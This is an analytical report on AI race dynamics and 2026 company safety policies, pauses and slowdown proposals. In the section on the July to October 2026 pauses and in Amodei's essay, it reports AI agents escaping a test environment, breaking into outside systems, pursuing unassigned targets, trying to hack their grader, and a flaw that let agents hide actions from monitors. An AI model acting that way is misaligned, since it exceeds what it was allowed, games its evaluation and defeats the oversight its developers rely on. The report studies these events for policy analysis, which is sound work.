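A player in this game bears all the risk of their own recklessness, whereas a lab in Gan's model bears only part of the danger it adds. In a suicide race, even a careful country could be destroyed by its rival's mistake. A player can avoid a setback by playing Safe or by losing, but neither would help much against an AI that nobody controls.

Suppose a setback wiped out both players' earnings, with a single draw deciding for both in a tie. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, always playing Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe would then be worth about 0.5 points instead of 5.4, while always playing Unsafe too would still be worth 6.8. Under the original rules, always playing Safe becomes the better of the two replies once the maximum risk passes about 92 per cent, but under the new rule it never does, because both players' chance of survival is the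 same with either reply. This is a simple example of Tan's argument about shared catastrophes.

Han and colleagues report that their own results also stay the same when racers share the setbacks. This offers limited reassurance about a race to AGI, because a setback in their model destroys only what a company has earned, and the loser of a short race has earned almost nothing. The citizens of a country that came second would have much more to lose.

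Shared danger could make real people more or less careful. Some would take more care because their choices could now hurt somebody else, and others would see less point in being careful if it no longer protected them. The experiment therefore can't settle whether Tegmark is right that governments would stop once they understood the danger. It gives some reason to doubt that a high personal risk is enough to make competitors cautious, though people who stand to lose about £2 may not think about risk as a president would. A closer test would put both players' participation fees at stake in every setback and give one player a head start, so that the leader could choose to use it for safety.

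### Officials and experts act out a race

RAND has studied people closer to the real decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour crisis simulations for policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. According to Girven, a member of the RAND team, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario, Two Moonshots.

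The participants advised the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had reached what it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

Their advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. They often proposed investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving companies access to government data, some of it classified. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an "entente" with China. In his plan, Amodei uses the word in almost the opposite sense, to mean a coalition against China.

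This fits the game theory better than the online experiment does. People who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures, and they gave less weight to the risk of destabilising relations with China. The online players had no such disagreement, because they knew from the rules exactly what winning was worth and how likely a setback was.

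The exercise did not test whether restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other. China's decision to race was part of the scenario, so participants could only choose how to respond to it. In most of the formal models, too, racing is the better response to a rival that is already racing.

The participants first had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's timetable depended on AGI being possible within a year, and the American company had an interest in saying that it had already succeeded. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI gave a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president deciding whether to join a race would have to rely largely on the claims of a company that wanted public support for racing.

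## What AI companies did under competition, 2025 to 2026

The race models predict that close rivals will make a company less careful than it would like to be. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their written safety commitments and cited their competitors as a reason, which lends the prediction some support. But in the summer of 2026, both also stopped valuable work because they thought it had become unsafe.

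### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or improve AI itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas would make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability would create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

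OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Tegmark on it.

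Keeping stronger safeguards than a rival that has none would require very little of OpenAI, so the condition about overall risk matters most. How strict that condition is depends on the danger. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help adds fairly little risk. This doesn't hold for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong, as in Gan's model. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it met the conditions, since an internal group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

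OpenAI didn't invoke the clause when it explained its decision to release Astra in 2026. The clause is therefore evidence that the company wants to be free to use it under pressure, but not yet that it does so.

The same update removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and that it could handle them through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

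Shorter reviews could mean less scrutiny or better tools. OpenAI said it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still carry out slower investigations. But the company partly chooses how often to release models, and its rivals' release dates surely influence that choice. Comparing how many serious problems came to light only after release under the longer and shorter reviews would show whether the faster tests were as good.

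### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

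Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason for giving up the pledge. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to competition it expected, before the pledge had made it fall behind any competitor.

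Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post that accompanied the policy. The capability levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had concluded that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

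The last reason could mean either that the pledge was useless because nobody could keep it, or that it was about to serve its purpose of stopping a company from building AI that it couldn't protect.

The argument about pace also depends on how careful rivals are, not only on whether they refuse to stop. In Gan's model, where the labs are equally careful, restraint by even one lab reduces the danger. A company's pause makes the world less safe only if its rivals are much less careful and take over its customers, staff or influence. Anthropic may be right that it is safer than its competitors, but Tan notes that some of their leaders have made the same claim about their own companies.

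### What replaced the pledge

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

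In the race models, caution is least risky for a company that has a clear lead or careful rivals, so these promises seem sensible. But they leave a large gap. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted this policy, were level with each other, and could not show that their models were safe. Neither would have a clear lead or face a rival that had shown its AI to be safe, so both could continue at full speed without breaking their word. This may be close to the real situation, since Amodei estimates that the leading companies are at most a few months apart and Pachocki has admitted that no lab has solved alignment.

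"Highly capable" is a demanding threshold too. For now, Anthropic applies it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The near-doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is not directly comparable, because METR's baseline was a more recent and possibly faster period. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

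Anthropic's existing precautions changed less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway, its board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the report.

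Outsiders mostly focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many people who follow the company closely believed it had gone back on its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a concession that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One participant replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times.

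The episode is good evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, but much poorer evidence that it reduces their spending on safety. Weaker promises also do harm, because companies that might have held back together will now find it harder to believe one another's pledges.

### The pauses of July to October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model, which had played no part in the attack, might have Critical cyber capability. The resulting slowdown could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

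Two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), describe the work the company had stopped. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI stopped work again after another of its models gained limited access to the internet in September. That pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began around 20 September.

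| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Use of its best models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, straight after the July incident | It restored a limited form "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | 28 August |
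| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Release on 3 September |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models, from about 20 September | 1 October |

In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved, over safety concerns, a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside systems during tests, said in August that it had suspended cyber evaluations by outsiders and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

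OpenAI's "pause" was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued in August. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first suspecting that the model had Critical capability. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI.

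The two pauses with a stated length add up to 25 days, far less than the years of extra research that Tegmark has in mind. Anthropic's old pledge could also have required a longer pause, one lasting until the safeguards existed.

### Why did they stop?

Altman's stated reason was that capability had begun to outpace safety. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he says the whole field will have to agree on standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, likewise said the company would accept slower internal development for the sake of safety.

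OpenAI's use of the time fits this account. It isolated its research systems from the internet, extended its monitoring, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems before other work. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. The danger was also real. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

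But a company that cared only about its profits might have done much the same. An escaped agent can damage its maker's network, and if it breaks into someone else's, the company can face lawsuits and lose customers. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Askell and colleagues say that ordinary commercial and legal pressures like these keep most products fairly safe. The pressures worked here because the harm came quickly and had identifiable victims, but they would do less to restrain a company whose model seemed well behaved today but might be uncontrollable in two years.

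If companies paused only after incidents that outsiders knew about or were bound to discover, liability and reputation would explain the pauses better than concern for safety. The September pause is slight evidence against that explanation, because the escape was limited and, according to OpenAI, contained. But OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then and may have expected the incident to become public. A pause prompted by a worrying internal result, with no victim and no publicity, would be much stronger evidence of concern for safety.

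Regulation probably explains part of the delay to Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that Californian and European rules now affect its safety practices, and published a separate document to show how it complies. OpenAI had also said in its own framework since April 2025 that it would halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Ignoring that rule would have been hard to explain to a regulator. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, and an official there said it did so voluntarily. The September pause is harder to explain by regulation, because an escape triggered it rather than a capability rating.

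OpenAI paused frontier model training while it was behind a rival in revenue and under pressure to grow. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. These figures don't support the explanation that *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest, which is that OpenAI paused because it had a comfortable lead.

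OpenAI did have a different kind of cushion. Astra was nearly ready, and Altman said that the August pause would affect more distant releases, so customers would hardly notice it for months. Only a pause that delayed OpenAI's next product while a rival was about to launch a better one would show whether the company would hold back without such a cushion. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may come closer to this, since OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for the following month, though Astra was still new.

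Liu also says some internet users suspected that the August pause was marketing, or that companies would learn to blame safety when a training run had gone badly. Astra's release soon afterwards makes a failed training run unlikely in its case. But if a model is never released, outsiders can't tell whether it was shelved for being dangerous or for being disappointing. Independent evaluators with access to the model could tell. If they could also read the company's internal messages from the days before a pause, they would learn what its leaders were worried about at the time.

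OpenAI says it accepted a competitive loss. The August post refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* reports a similar claim about September. Neither source gives a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is only about five hours of the company's revenue at its second-quarter rate. The delay to its research must have cost more, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

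### How much goes to safety?

No leading AI company seems to publish the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety, measured the same way each year. Such figures would make it easier to tell whether competition reduces safety investment, because researchers could compare them with how close each company's rivals were at the time.

OpenAI has disclosed that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. If those models used 30 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power, for instance, monitoring would use 6 per cent of the total. The figure covers only catching bad behaviour, not research into how to give models the right goals.

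This figure is also different from OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. As its models became more dangerous, a company could spend more on monitoring every year while the share going to alignment research fell.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition, no company got above a C+ overall or above a D for its preparations against existential risks. Tegmark heads the institute, but outside experts give the grades, and they have to rely mainly on what companies publish or tell them. The index supports the claim that companies prepare poorly for the worst risks, but it can't show that competition is the reason, because a company with no rivals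 might also prepare poorly.

### Does a careful leader pull the others up?

Anthropic has long answered the charge that it feeds the race by saying it hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts good practices puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. By 2026 Anthropic had more than two years of experience by which to judge this theory, and its own assessment was mixed.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the theory. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later built filters like the ones it uses to block help with biological weapons. OpenAI documents some of this influence in its 2025 framework, where it notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It also credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria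 for which risks to track, so good ideas don't come only from the company with the best reputation for safety.

But governments were also pressing companies to publish frameworks of this kind. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and some might have published them regardless of what Anthropic did. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since made such documents compulsory for leading developers. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped inform these laws. If so, its example may have had more effect through legislation than through competition, and the laws also cover companies that feel no pressure to imitate it.

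The theory has done worse with measures that require large sacrifices. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well, and it admits that this mostly didn't happen. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt strong protection against the theft of models by states, but doesn't promise to provide that protection alone. Its pledge to pause, which required the largest sacrifice, didn't spread to other companies, and Anthropic removed it from its own policy.

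The pauses of 2026 are a less clear test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic held back some of its work that summer and delayed training a new model in November, but it had similar incidents of its own to respond to, so it may not have been following OpenAI.

OpenAI's monitoring system could provide a better test of the race to the top. Under its current policy, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard greatly reduces an important risk and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, but it doesn't have to delay a model to do so. If Anthropic and others adopt monitoring as extensive as OpenAI's, which takes roughly a fifth more computing power for the models they monitor, the race to the top will have worked for an expensive measure.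 The evidence would be stronger if they did this before they had a serious accident of their own or a regulator required it.

One company's poor example can also lead others to be less careful. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a single rival behaves badly enough, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. The least careful company could therefore have more influence than the most careful one over whether others take the most expensive precautions. Laws could limit that influence by setting a minimum for everyone, but as Anthropic describes the laws it cites, they require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, not to pause.

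## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

According to a panel on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, at the end of July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for a slower race. They wrote that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. That complaint fits both an assurance game, in which a company may slow down if it sees its rivals doing so, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would keep racing anyway.

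### Amodei's three steps

Amodei echoed the letter's title in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, but he now wanted one for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

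He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't require halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to fix operational weaknesses, work on alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and develop better tests.

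Like Pachocki, Amodei thinks alignment research needs capable models. But waiting for such models is also risky, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model no longer slow down once their AI is far beyond what safety research can handle.

Amodei's first step is to put independent evaluators, such as METR's, inside every leading company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic. The evaluators get desks, passes, company computers and about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and they can talk to employees directly. They publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. Such evaluators could also warn rivals early of cheating, which helps firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

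The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. One option is a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and thinks it is barely possible.

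Infobae pointed out that Anthropic had committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders monitor it. Every measure that would slow Anthropic down still depended on other companies or governments.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

How long Amodei is willing to slow down depends on how far ahead the democracies are. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he guessed that a country with a two-year lead could perhaps spend six months, a quarter of that lead, on safety. He now thinks American models are six to twelve months ahead, and a quarter of that would be six weeks to three months.

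However, China might also slow down if the United States did. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, about half of Chinese developers' ability to keep up comes from following American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models (distillation). They can also buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, and concentrate on methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The second figure is much less certain because it rests largely on one think tank's calculation from the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in computing power.

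Suppose American developers working at full speed would reach some level of capability in month 24. Chinese developers would reach it in month 31 by following them, or in month 38 on their own. The American lead is then 7 months (L), but it would be 14 months (I) if China learned nothing from America. If the Americans delay by D months and China keeps its pace, China still arrives in month 31 and the lead is L − D. If China relies on following, its arrival is also delayed by D months, but to no later than month 38, so the lead is the smaller of L and I − D.

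| American delay | Lead left if China keeps its pace | Lead left if China learns from American models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7 months | 7 months |
| **3 months** | 4 months | 7 months |
| **7 months** | 0 | 7 months |
| **10 months** | China leads by 3 months | 4 months |
| **14 months** | China leads by 7 months | 0 |

If the United States wants to finish at least four months ahead, it can delay by three months in the first case and ten in the second. The real situation probably falls between the two, because Chinese developers would still have many existing American models and ideas to work through. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American companies' computing power would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

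The article gives a more favorable assessment of having companies wait longer before releasing finished models. China can't easily learn from a model it can't use, so the real gap might even widen. But this would only partly substitute for pacing. Companies would have more time to prevent customers from misusing a model, but the model would already be running in the laboratory and could help build the next one, so the danger of losing control would grow as fast as before.

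Even the ten months in the favourable case are less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Getting that much time without falling behind requires either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

### What remains of the entente

Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping democracies in the lead. In his September essay, he urges the United States not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants to prevent unauthorised distillation and urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In a policy paper about the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead, and that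 their task is largely to avoid squandering their advantage.

The biggest change since 2024 is in how Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. He no longer wants them to scale up as fast as they can, but he still wants to deny chips to their rivals, so their lead now depends much more on holding China back. He also wants to seek agreements with Beijing earlier, while the US and China are still fairly close in AI capability.

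The New Indian Express objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if China slowed down more, but some of his measures would help more than others. In the example, if the United States stopped China from learning anything from American models, its lead would double from 7 months to 14. But it could still delay by at most ten months and keep a four-month lead, because China would reach the same level by itself in month 38 either way. Chip controls could delay China beyond month 38, which would allow more time for safety work, while a ban on distillation would mainly widen the lead.

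The newspaper's better objection draws on Roussel and colleagues' finding that a careful leader can tempt a less fearful rival to race. In their model, that temptation ends when the rival becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it runs short of chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with Beijing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) adds that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Stopping distillation and withholding chips may gain time, but they also make it harder for China to believe that Amodei is offering anything other than permanent second place.

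### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Amodei acknowledges that his second step is legally difficult. On 18 September, six days after his essay appeared, an antitrust suit challenged the idea of companies slowing down together.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three steelmakers agree to produce less steel, they break the law even if they never discuss prices, because scarcer steel costs more. AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly would similarly be agreeing to give customers less than competition would.

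American courts have had little sympathy for the defence that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is bad for the public. In 1969 the government accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by accepting a court order against such agreements. Although the carmakers allegedly held back a technology that protects people, and AI companies would be holding back one that may endanger them, both kinds of agreement limit competition in research.

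A company can lawfully decide by itself to slow down, and many kinds of cooperation are also still lawful. Companies can generally share safety research and warnings about attacks, write voluntary technical standards and run joint research projects, provided they don't use these as cover for limiting what they sell. If they notify the government of a joint research project, a 1993 law requires courts to weigh the project's benefits against its harms and limits the damages they can award. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. They face serious legal risk if they promise one another to limit their models' capabilities.

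A plaintiff would have to prove that such a promise exists. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, but publicly praising a plan is not agreeing to carry it out. The game theory suggests that an agreement to go slowly works best with clear limits, ways for each side to check on the other, and known penalties for cheating. A cartel needs the same things, so the features that would make an agreement effective would also make it easier to prove in court.

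The government could solve this antitrust problem. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them, but private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join agreements the government sponsors. Congress could also pass an exemption, and NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants limited ones for cooperation on safety. Without such help, companies would have to wait for the courts, and antitrust cases usually take years.

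### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the slowdown within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Trump agrees with Amodei that China must not catch up, but he has been more willing to trade with it. NDTV reports that he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing has avoided buying so that its own chip industry can grow. His administration has also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models, partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths used in American missiles and drones. Amodei's plan requires the US government to slow its own companies and confront China over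 chips, and Trump has been reluctant to do either.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It therefore partly fulfils his first step, but it doesn't limit the pace of development or give companies legal protection to agree on limits themselves.

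### A waiting period before AI builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. The law would limit how fast AI could improve itself, and developers could take models past certain levels of capability only if safety and security had improved to match. The government could block a model's release or its training.

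The speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and would let an agency lengthen the wait. He wants to draw a line between two extremes. Companies have used AI for years for routine work, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a future AI could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human understanding or intervention. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and that AI may soon be capable of it.

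A three-month wait before a company can use its newest AI for research delays its next model by less than three months. Suppose the company needs six months to build that model with an old AI, but only four with its newest one. If it has to use the old AI for the first three months, it does half the work in that time and the other half in two months with the newest AI, so the model takes five months instead of four. If the newest AI could do the whole job in a week, the model would still take just over three months. The delay is therefore short while AI is only a modest help in research, and longest when AI could do nearly everything, which is when people have the least time to understand what it is building.

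*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland says it is generous to assume that the rule would cover every improvement. A two-month delay would use less than a third of a seven-month lead, so Amodei can propose a speed limit and still expect the United States to finish first.

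Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if companies kept it up throughout. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. Such work is hard to separate from work on capabilities. For example, if a new model finds a bug in the training code, fixing it may make the next model both safer and more capable.

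### Anthropic slows down alone

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and protect it better against theft. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and saying that no accident or suspected accident prompted it.

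If so, the delay is better evidence of concern for safety than OpenAI's pauses, which followed escapes that exposed the company to lawsuits. It also goes beyond what Anthropic promised in September. But Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company knew the original November date or will see the run begin. The delay also wasn't new, since Anthropic had told investors in its October share-sale prospectus that it had put off pre-training for more than a month. Because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did postpone something.

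The delay may have had less effect than it appears. Lifland estimates from his model that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the run later with better methods. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety. If they stay there, that could matter more than the six-week delay, because it changes how the company divides its effort.

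### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to keep getting smarter but think there should be limits on how far it exceeds people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

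Their reason for a limit differs from Amodei's. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too intelligent for them to understand. If they are right, solving alignment would not make it safe to race, because the winner could still be unable to judge or correct its AI's decisions.

They suggest measuring intelligence at first by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each word from four equally likely ones. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, even though they would be useful to competitors. It wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

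ModelTalk's Nathan Lambert raised the problem in September that nobody can really measure the frontier they are supposed to pace. A shared measure would help, but perplexity is an imperfect one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who first proposed it, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the improvement models get from reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that others can't check. Language models also already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone can't show how much smarter than people they are.

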